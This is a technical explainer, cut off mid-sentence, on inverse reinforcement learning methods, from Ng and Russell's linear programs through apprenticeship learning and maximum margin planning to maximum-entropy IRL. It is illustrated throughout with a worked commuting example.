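# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and other methods that estimate a single reward function

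## What is inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each thing a person or machine might do in each situation, with higher numbers for better choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a map from rewards to behaviour, and IRL as the inverse of that map.

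People can often do a task well but find it hard to specify. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging into dense traffic. A designer might give an action +1 if it brings the car's speed closer to its neighbour's and −1 if it does the opposite. That reward leaves out the gap to the cars in front and behind, and each added term needs more tuning by trial and error. IRL would instead start from recordings of drivers merging and estimate the trade-offs they make. The survey's best-known success is a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers used flight data to estimate an expert pilot's preferences over 24 measured quantities, then used the resulting reward to train the helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Google Maps has since applied IRL to 110 million trips, fitting a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. Rawat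 and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the gain in route quality at 16 to 24 per cent and know of no larger published application.

### The Markov decision process

Most work on IRL models the demonstrator (the person or agent whose behaviour is recorded, often called the expert) as acting in a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. A driver's trip from home to the office illustrates all five.

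The states are the situations the driver can be in: at home, stuck in a jam, at the office. The actions are the choices open in each state. At home the driver can take the motorway or go through town; in a jam the driver can only wait. The dynamics, written $T(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The reward $r(s,a)$ scores each action in each state. Suppose this driver counts each minute on the road and each euro of toll as −1.

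| Choice | Where it leads | Minutes | Toll (euros) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, take the motorway | office (probability 0.8) or jam (0.2) | 20 | 3 | −23 |
| At home, go through town | office | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| In the jam, wait | office | 30 | 0 | −30 |

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The commute takes at most two steps, so we can use $\gamma = 1$. In problems that never end, $\gamma$ must be below 1 to keep the total reward finite.

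A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a path, a sequence of states and actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a path $\tau$ of $k$ steps as

$$p(\tau) = I(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{k-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

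where $I(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$. (They also let the policy vary with the time step.) A driver who tosses a coin each morning between motorway and town will end up in the jam with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The first factor comes from the driver and the second from the road.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that a policy collects on average from state $s$ onwards. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value, and its values, marked with a star, satisfy the Bellman equations:

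$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

For the commute, one can solve them by working backwards from the end. The office is worth 0 and the jam −30, so taking the motorway is worth −23 + 0.2 × (−30) = −29. Going through town is worth −30. The optimal policy is to take the motorway, which is better by one minute.

### The inverse problem

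In the inverse problem, the table has no reward column, but we have a record of what the driver did. Arora and Doshi formally define the input as an MDP without its reward, together with either the demonstrator's policy or a set of demonstrated paths. The task is to find the reward that best explains that policy or those paths. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses this setup, with known dynamics and a data set of paths.

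A policy covers every state, including states the demonstrator never reaches, while paths are a finite sample and cover only the states visited along them. Complete policies are rarely available, as Arora and Doshi point out, but recordings of real traffic already exist.

The problem was studied long before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. (A control law is a policy, and a performance index corresponds to the reward.) He analysed it fully for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses. In the 1980s, economists studied a closely related problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices.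 In machine learning, the usual starting points are a three-page abstract by Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and the paper that followed it, by Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Most later methods return a single reward function rather than all the ones that fit, as Kalman had sought.

### Why look for the reward?

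Behavioural cloning uses demonstrations more directly, by copying them. It treats each recorded state and action as a labelled example and trains a model to predict the action from the state. It does not assume that the demonstrator has a goal, and it needs neither a reward nor a solution of the Bellman equations.

One argument for inferring a reward instead of copying behavior directly is that a reward is compact. A policy for navigating a whole city has to specify a turn at every junction for every destination, while the preferences behind those turns may be captured by a few numbers. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

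The other argument is that a reward can be reused in new situations. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a jam from 0.2 to 0.5. A cloned policy still takes the motorway, where the drive now averages 35 minutes. Someone who knows the driver's reward can put the new probability into the Bellman equations and find that the town route, at −30, beats the motorway, at −38 with the toll included. Arora and Doshi trace to Russell the argument that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously that a reward can "in principle" transfer to unseen dynamics, but that demonstrations from a single environment only partly determine it.

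There is much less reason to find the true reward when nothing changes between the demonstrations and their use. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the demonstrator's, as measured by the demonstrator's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Demonstrating a preference can also be harder than stating it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of someone who wants coffee at eight every morning, and who can say so much more easily than make the coffee at eight for several days while a machine watches.

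### Features, linear rewards and nonlinear rewards

An MDP with a million states has at least a million unknown rewards, far too many to estimate one by one from a few paths. The usual remedy is to describe each state and action by a short list of measured properties, called features, and to compute the reward from those. In the commute the features $\phi(s,a)$ are minutes and euros. A linear reward is a weighted sum of them,

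$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a),$$

and the reward parameters $\theta$ are the weights, here (−1, −1). IRL then has two numbers to find. Linear rewards are still standard in theoretical work; Villin and colleagues assume one, with features known in advance.

Linearity brings a convenient shortcut. Define the feature expectations of a policy as the average discounted total of each feature along the paths it produces:

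$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Always taking the motorway costs 3 euros and takes 26 minutes on average, since one trip in five includes a 30-minute wait. Always going through town takes 30 minutes and has no toll. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, $\theta^\top\mu(\pi)$, which gives the −29 and −30 found earlier. As Gleave and Toyer explain, a policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's therefore earns as much as the demonstrator under the true reward, even though the true weights are unknown.

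In practice, the demonstrator's feature expectations are estimated by averaging over the recorded paths, which can introduce error before any reward enters the calculation. For example, if three of ten recorded mornings on the motorway had jams, the estimate would be 29 minutes, while the true figure is 26.

A weighted sum cannot express every preference. For example, a driver may be happy on narrow roads by day and on wide roads at night, but hate narrow roads in the dark. If "narrow" and "dark" each carry no penalty alone, a weighted sum gives no penalty to the two together. The designer could add "narrow and dark" as a third feature, but only after thinking of it. A nonlinear reward is a more flexible function of the features, such as a decision tree or a neural network, so these combinations can be learned from the data. For a network, $\theta$ stands for its weights. The shortcut through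 feature expectations no longer works with a nonlinear reward, because how often a route is narrow and how often it is dark do not determine how often it is both.

### Too many rewards fit

If every reward is zero, every policy collects a total of zero, so all policies are optimal, including the demonstrator's. The zero reward therefore explains any behaviour. It fits a driver who always takes the motorway as well as one who never does. A constant reward has the same effect, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, because if every step gives a reward of $c$ forever, the discounted total is $c/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy.

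Ruling out these trivial answers still leaves many rewards that explain the driver's choice. Taking the motorway is optimal whenever $\theta^\top(26, 3) \ge \theta^\top(30, 0)$, which holds for half of all possible pairs of weights. One of these pairs describes a driver who is indifferent to time and enjoys paying tolls. Even if we use common sense to fix the weight on minutes at −1, we can infer only that this driver values a euro at no more than 4/3 of a minute, or 80 seconds. Potential shaping adds further ambiguity, since it can use any function of the state to alter the reward without changing the policy it implies.

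More than one reward function can make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal, so every method has to add a rule for choosing among them. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this ambiguity degeneracy and treats it as a key issue whether the input is a full policy or a set of paths. Rawat and Rust describe the different algorithms as different principles for choosing a reward function.

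After choosing a reward function, a method may report only a point estimate, which is a single best value of the reward parameters with no distribution around it. For example, it might estimate that a euro is worth half a minute to the driver, without giving the probability of other values.

A posterior is a probability distribution over reward functions. It combines a prior, which is how plausible each reward seemed beforehand, with evidence from the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir brought this approach to IRL in 2007. If the prior makes every value of a euro between 0 and 2 minutes equally likely, and the driver is known to choose optimally, then the recorded mornings on the motorway leave every value between 0 and 4/3 minutes equally likely.

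A point estimate and the posterior can give different predictions when the chance of a jam changes. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the motorway takes 27.5 minutes on average and remains the better choice only for a driver who values a euro at less than 5/6 of a minute. Point estimates of half a minute and one minute fit the recorded mornings equally well, but the first now predicts the motorway and the second the town route. The posterior gives a probability of 5/8 that the driver takes the motorway.

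## How did the first methods choose one reward?

The machine-learning methods published between 2000 and 2006 choose a reward by its margin, which is how much more reward the demonstrated behaviour earns than the alternatives. They differ in which alternatives they compare, and in whether they aim to find the reward itself or use it only to find a policy.

### Ng and Russell's linear programs

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with the easiest case. The observer knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's whole policy, there are finitely many states, and the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. Relabel the actions so that $a_1$ stands for the demonstrator's choice in every state. Let $P_{a_1}$ be the matrix whose row $s$ lists the probabilities of moving from $s$ to each state under that choice, and $P_a$ the same matrix for some other action $a$.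 If $R$ and $V$ list the rewards and the policy's values state by state, then

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action does better in any state. The demonstrator collects $R(s)$ whatever the action, so only the value of the next state matters. In lecture slides on the paper, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition from the Bellman equations: $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ for every $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives

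$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

The inequality applies row by row, so each state contributes one linear inequality for each action the demonstrator did not take. A reward makes the policy optimal exactly when it satisfies all of these inequalities.

To see what they look like for the commute, put the cost of a trip on the road the driver uses. The states are home, clear motorway, jammed motorway, town and office. The motorway turns out clear with probability 0.8 and jammed with probability 0.2, and every road ends at the office. The driver has a real choice only at home, which leaves one inequality with any content:

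$$0.8\,R(\text{clear}) + 0.2\,R(\text{jam}) \ge R(\text{town}).$$

The driver's true rewards, −23, −53 and −30, satisfy it by a margin of 1. The trivial reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it. Slides from Brown University (2024) note that one could pass the inequalities to a solver without any objective, but the inequalities leave the reward under-constrained.

Ng and Russell therefore added an objective. They kept it linear, so that the whole problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation that standard software solves quickly:

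$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$$

subject to the inequalities above and to $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$. Here $P_a(s)$ is row $s$ of $P_a$. The sum is the margin. In each state it takes the gap between the demonstrator's action and the next-best one, then adds up the gaps. Without the bound $R_{\max}$, doubling every reward would double the margin and the program would have no solution. The last term subtracts $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. The minimum is not itself linear, but a standard trick removes it: give each state an extra variable, require it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps, and maximise the sum of these variables.

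For the commute, with $R_{\max} = 1$, one can solve the program by hand. Home and office always get a reward of zero, and the other rewards depend on $\lambda$.

| Penalty λ | Clear motorway | Jammed motorway | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| between 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| between 0.8 and 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a small penalty, sitting in a jam gets the same reward as driving on an open road. Jams happen only on the route the driver picked, so a high reward for jams widens the margin. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 0.5, this driver would switch to the town route, but the motorway is still the better route under every nonzero reward in the table.

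The bottom row shows that too large a penalty brings back the trivial answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) analyses how to set $\lambda$ to get the sparsest reward that is not zero everywhere. In the commute example, this $\lambda$ is just under 1, and the reward keeps only the driver's dislike of town.

### Large state spaces and recorded paths

The matrices are too large to work with when there are very many states, and impossible to write down when states are continuous. For those problems, Ng and Russell used a linear reward, $R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i \phi_i(s)$. The value of a policy is then $V = \sum_i \theta_i V_i$, where $V_i$ is its value when feature $\phi_i$ is the only reward. This leaves only a few unknowns, the weights $\theta_i$.

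An infinite state space still imposes infinitely many inequalities, so they checked only a finite sample of states, $S_0$. It may also happen that no weighted sum of the chosen features makes the policy optimal, apart from zero. They therefore allowed violations at a price:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{s \in S_0} \min_{a \ne a_1} p\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a_1)} V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)} V(s')\Big), \qquad |\theta_i| \le 1,$$

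where $p(x) = x$ when $x$ is positive and $2x$ when it is negative. A shortfall counts double, and the problem remains a linear program.

Their last algorithm needs only recorded paths. It estimates the demonstrator's $V_i$ at the start state by averaging the discounted total of feature $i$ over the recordings. These averages are the feature expectations under another name. The algorithm then works in a loop:

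1. Start a list of policies with a random one, and simulate it to estimate its own feature totals.
2. Choose weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximise the sum of $p(\hat V^{E} - \hat V^{\pi_j})$, where $\hat V^{E}$ is the demonstrator's estimated value and $\hat V^{\pi_j}$ that of policy $j$ on the list.
3. Compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2. Stop when the reward looks satisfactory.

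Step 3 solves a complete reinforcement learning problem on every pass. This inner loop dominates the running time of most later methods as well.

Ng and Russell demonstrated the algorithms on simple problems with finite or continuous state spaces. They did not settle what happens when the dynamics are estimated. A reward can satisfy every inequality under the estimated probabilities but violate some under the true ones. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that no earlier work had ruled this out, and replaces the linear program with a version of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. In its experiments, this method more often returned a reward that made the policy optimal under the true dynamics. One plausible reason is that Ng and Russell's objective adds margins across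 states, so a large margin in one state can make up for a margin of zero in another, where even a tiny error in the dynamics can reverse which action is preferred.

The idea is still in use. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, states it as an optimization problem in which the demonstrated action must score at least one unit higher than each alternative in every state, with a penalty for any shortfall.

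### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng gave up the aim of finding the demonstrator's reward and asked only for a policy that earns as much of it. Suppose the true reward is linear, with features between 0 and 1 and weights $\theta^*$ whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Let $\mu_E$ be the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of them. Then

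$$\big|\theta^{*\top}\mu(\tilde\pi) - \theta^{*\top}\mu_E\big| \;\le\; \lVert\theta^*\rVert_2 \, \lVert\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\rVert_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the difference between the two policies' returns. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of a weight vector is at most the sum of its entries' absolute values. The argument doesn't depend on which weights are the true ones, so the policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's under every linear reward of that size.

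To find such a policy, their algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and solving for the best response to it:

1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weights $\theta$, with length at most 1, that maximise the smallest of the margins $\theta^\top(\mu_E - \mu_j)$ over all the policies found so far. Call that margin $t$.
3. If $t \le \varepsilon$, stop.
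4. Compute the optimal policy for the reward $\theta^\top\phi$ and its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 resembles the step in Ng and Russell's path-based algorithm, but the limit on the length of $\theta$ makes it a quadratic program, the same one that a support vector machine solves to separate the demonstrator's point from the points of the other policies. Abbeel and Ng also gave a projection version that needs no quadratic program solver. It keeps a point $\bar\mu$, which starts at $\mu_0$. After each new policy, it moves $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and the new policy's feature expectations. The next weights are the difference $\mu_E - \bar\mu$.

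For example, a driver takes the motorway three days in four and averages 27 minutes and 2.25 euros in tolls per trip, so $\mu_E = (27, 2.25)$. If the projection version starts from the policy of always going through town, at (30, 0), its first weights are (−3, 2.25). The optimal policy for these weights is to take the motorway, at (26, 3). The line from (30, 0) to (26, 3) passes through $\mu_E$ three quarters of the way along, so the algorithm stops. Rescaling the features to lie between 0 and 1 would not change this result.

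Neither policy on the list matches the driver, but a mixture does. Before each trip, it picks the motorway with probability 3/4 and the route through town otherwise. In general, when the algorithm stops, the list contains, for each possible $\theta$, a policy that does nearly as well as the demonstrator, but different weights may need different policies. Since nobody knows the true weights, Abbeel and Ng suggested two ways to finish. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or use a further quadratic program to find the mixture closest to $\mu_E$, which needs at most $k + 1$ policies for $k$ features.

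Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to turn any such mixture of policies into an ordinary policy with the same value. Their method computes the expected discounted number of times each policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, then averages these counts over the mixture. In each state, the new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its averaged count. Syed and colleagues also used a single linear program to search over the counts directly. This program returns a policy but no reward, and it ran up to a hundred times faster than the iterative algorithm they compared it with.

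The commute example shows that the reward was already incidental in Abbeel and Ng's method. The only nonzero weights in the run above, (−3, 2.25), describe a driver who dislikes long drives and enjoys tolls. If the run starts from the motorway instead, the first weights are (1, −0.75), which describe a driver who enjoys long drives and dislikes tolls. Yet both runs return the same mixture.

### How much data and computation does it take?

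Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

iterations. The proof shows that each new policy shrinks the distance to $\mu_E$ by at least a fixed proportion for as long as that distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. The number of states does not appear in the bound, although it does affect the cost of computing each optimal policy.

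Recorded paths give only an estimate of $\mu_E$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

paths. That can be a very large number. With 64 features and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can collect more than 100 in total, and a 95 per cent assurance of coming within 10 of the demonstrator takes about 100,000 paths.

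In practice Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer paths. They tested these same settings on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The learned policy performed close to the demonstrator's level after a handful of paths. Copying the demonstrator's action in each visited state, and acting at random elsewhere, took many more paths to do as well. Two other imitators, which used one rule for each region, never performed as well because their rules were too coarse to express the demonstrator's policy.

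Their other experiment used a simulated motorway on which the learner's car always travels faster than the traffic and can steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. After 30 iterations, the researchers picked a policy for each style by inspection. All five policies looked like the styles they came from, and the collision figures show how close they were.

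| Style | Demonstrator, share of time in collision | Learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

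The weights mostly make sense. The last two demonstrators collided equally often, but only the one who was trying to collide gets a large weight on collisions. Other weights have no basis in the demonstrations. The middle-lane driver never entered the left or the right lane, yet the fitted reward penalises the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left (−0.51 against −0.28). No true reward existed for these styles, so the experiment could test only the behaviour.

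### Maximum margin planning

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) instead addressed route planning for outdoor robots. A robot's sensors supply maps of slope, vegetation and obstacles, and its route planner needs a cost for each cell. Engineers set these costs by hand, adjusting them until the robot drove sensibly. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn the costs from routes a person had drawn, and then plan on maps the person had never seen. Their method therefore takes several examples, each with its own map, start and goal, and returns one set of weights for all of them.

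Let $y_i$ be the demonstrated path on map $i$, $f_i(y)$ the feature totals along a path $y$, and $L_i(y)$ a loss that measures how far $y$ departs from the demonstration. A simple loss is the number of cells on $y$ that the demonstrator did not visit. In its simplest form, the method solves

$$\min_{\theta,\zeta}\; \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \zeta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\top f_i(y_i) + \zeta_i \;\ge\; \max_y\big[\theta^\top f_i(y) + L_i(y)\big].$$

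The constraint requires the demonstrated path to score better than every other path by at least the other path's loss. A path that strays by one cell need only be worse by 1, while one that shares nothing with the demonstration must be much worse. This varying gap is the structured margin; a fixed margin would require the same gap for a near-copy of the demonstrated path as for a disastrous one. The slack $\zeta_i$ lets an example violate the constraint for a penalty set by $C$. This keeps the problem solvable when the examples conflict, but it does not model why a demonstrator errs.

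One can write this as a quadratic program with a constraint for every state, action and example, but for a realistic map it becomes too large to solve. Ratliff and colleagues moved the constraints into the objective instead:

$$c(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\max_y\big[\theta^\top f_i(y) + L_i(y)\big] - \theta^\top f_i(y_i)\Big).$$

This function is convex, but it has kinks where the best path changes. At a kink there is no gradient, so the method uses a subgradient, the slope of any line that touches the function there and never rises above it. Let $y_i^*$ be the path that attains the maximum. Then a subgradient is

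$$g = \lambda\theta + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_i(y_i^*) - f_i(y_i)\big),$$

and each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. Finding $y_i^*$ is an ordinary planning problem in which every cell has its loss added to its reward, so any fast planner will do. If the planner's path crosses more grass than the person's, the step lowers the reward for grass. A constant step size quickly brings the weights near the best solution, while steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ reach it more slowly.

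In an example where a driver always takes the motorway, the loss for going through town is 1 and the weights start at zero. The town route then scores 1 and the motorway 0, so $y^*$ is town, and town's features minus the motorway's are (30, 0) − (26, 3) = (4, −3). A step of size 0.1 gives weights (−0.4, 0.3), which score the motorway 2.5 higher than town. The loss requires a lead of only 1, so the $\lambda$ term shrinks the weights to (−0.16, 0.12), where the lead is exactly 1.

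Ratliff and colleagues tried maximum margin planning on aerial images. Given a single example path that kept to the road, it learned costs that made a planner follow roads elsewhere on the map. Given an example that stayed under trees, it learned costs that kept the route hidden. With laser data collected by helicopter, the learned routes avoided buildings and grass and often matched the person's route closely. They also trained a classifier to predict the next move from the current position. Its predictions were right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but the paths it produced matched the examples poorly. A trainer also assigned costs by labelling regions, and these led to worse routes than the learned costs, even though the trainer had already seen the learned costs.

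Maximum margin planning does not assume that a true reward produced the demonstrations. Ratliff and colleagues contrast it with feature matching, which they regard as making the stronger assumption that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally and that the learner can match the feature expectations. Syed and colleagues nonetheless describe maximum margin planning as an attempt to learn the true reward. The learned reward can be used to imitate the demonstrations or to estimate the true reward, but the training objective measures only how well the planned paths agree with the demonstrated ones. Later versions replaced the weighted sum of features with boosted trees and other nonlinear functions.

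### What each rule makes of the same driver

We can apply all of these rules to the driver who always takes the motorway and whose true weights are −1 per minute and −1 per euro. The last column gives the chance of a jam above which the driver should switch to the town route under each reward.

| Rule | Weight per minute | Weight per euro of toll | Switches to town above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's linear-reward program: largest margin, each weight between −1 and 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.43 |
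| Abbeel and Ng's max-margin step, starting from town: largest margin, weight vector of length at most 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Maximum margin planning: smallest weights that give the required margin | −0.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Maximum margin planning with no positive weights allowed | −0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The driver's true reward | −1 | −1 | 0.23 |

The first three rewards treat tolls as a benefit. The driver's route has tolls and the alternative has none, so a positive weight on tolls widens the margin between them. This is consistent with the recordings, because the driver never chose a toll-free route over one with tolls. The second and third rules give the same ratio between the weights, since both limit the length of the weight vector and there is only one alternative route.

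The fourth row adds the designer's knowledge that nobody likes paying tolls. Ratliff and colleagues introduced such sign constraints because A*, the route planner they used, needs every step to have a positive cost. The constraint brings the switching point closer to the true one, but the estimate is now that tolls do not matter at all. Bayesian researchers later interpreted rules like these as choosing the most probable reward under particular priors, which makes such assumptions explicit.

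None of these rewards gives a probability for any route except the best one. A driver who takes the motorway three days in four fits an optimal policy only if the two routes are worth exactly the same to them. For someone who dislikes long drives, that means valuing a euro at 4/3 of a minute. The same condition applies to a driver who takes the motorway 99 days in 100.

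## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning work?

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) assigns a probability to every path the demonstrator could take. It can therefore model a driver who takes the motorway three days in four and a different route on the fourth, even if the driver doesn't value the two routes exactly equally. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model taxi drivers' routes.

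Drivers vary widely in the routes they choose. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), cites earlier research on 102 drivers, in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. The paper also reports a survey in which 21 students chose among seven routes for a familiar trip. No route attracted more than eight students under any conditions, and 15 students changed their choice with the time of day or the weather. A single reward can make all of these choices optimal only if it scores the chosen routes equally, as a reward of zero everywhere does. It cannot make each of them better than the alternatives by a clear margin, which is the aim of maximum margin planning.

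### Many distributions match the same features

MaxEnt IRL keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the model's feature expectations match the demonstrator's, but many different behaviors can satisfy that requirement. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles on that trip.

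A simpler version of the commute shows how much distributions over routes can differ while matching the same average. It has no jams, so each route takes a fixed time: 26 minutes by the motorway, 28 by an added ring road and 30 by the town route. Travel time in minutes is the only feature, and the recorded trips average 27. All three distributions below match that average.

| Distribution | Motorway | Ring road | Town | Entropy |
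|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never the ring road | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.56 |
| Never the town route | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.90 |

The entropy of a distribution over paths $\tau$ is

$$H(P) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau).$$

Entropy is zero when one path has all the probability, and largest when all paths are equally likely. MaxEnt IRL picks the matching distribution with the highest entropy, on the reasoning that any other choice would assume a preference that the features don't support. For example, the distribution in the top row gives zero probability to the ring road, though an average of 27 minutes is no evidence that the driver avoids it.

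This reasoning assumes that the feature averages contain all the relevant information about the driver. If the recordings showed that the driver never took the ring road but still averaged 27 minutes, the model would still give the ring road a probability of 0.268. To fix this, the designer would have to add a feature that distinguishes the ring road from the other two routes.

### Deriving the path distribution

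Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along path $\tau$, and $\mu_E$ the average of these totals over the recorded paths. The dynamics are deterministic, so each action leads to one known state and the driver's choices fix the whole path. (Random outcomes complicate the derivation.) The problem is

$$\max_P\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \mu_E, \qquad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

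To solve it, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint. Each feature gets its own multiplier, and together these form a vector $\theta$. The requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 gets a single number $\eta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \theta^\top\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) - \mu_E\Big) + \eta\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

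$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta^\top f(\tau) + \eta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau) = e^{\eta - 1}\, e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}.$$

The factor $e^{\eta-1}$ is the same for every path, so it must be whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. This gives the central formula of MaxEnt IRL:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta^\top f(\tau')}.$$

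$Z(\theta)$ is called the partition function. The exponent $\theta^\top f(\tau)$ has the form of a total linear reward, so the multipliers that enforce feature matching serve as the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely.

For the three-route commute, the weight that matches the average is −0.417 per minute, which makes a route about 1.5 times as likely as one that takes a minute longer. Doubling the weight leaves the motorway as the best route but raises its probability from 0.62 to 0.82, whereas doubling every reward would change nothing under the earlier methods, which assume optimal choices. These probabilities describe the driver's choice of route under one fitted reward, not our uncertainty about that reward.

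The formula also supports another argument for maximising entropy. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, notes that it minimises the worst-case log loss. Log loss is a penalty of $-\log P(\tau)$ when the driver takes path $\tau$. Suppose the driver's true habits follow some other distribution $Q$ that also averages 27 minutes. The expected loss is then

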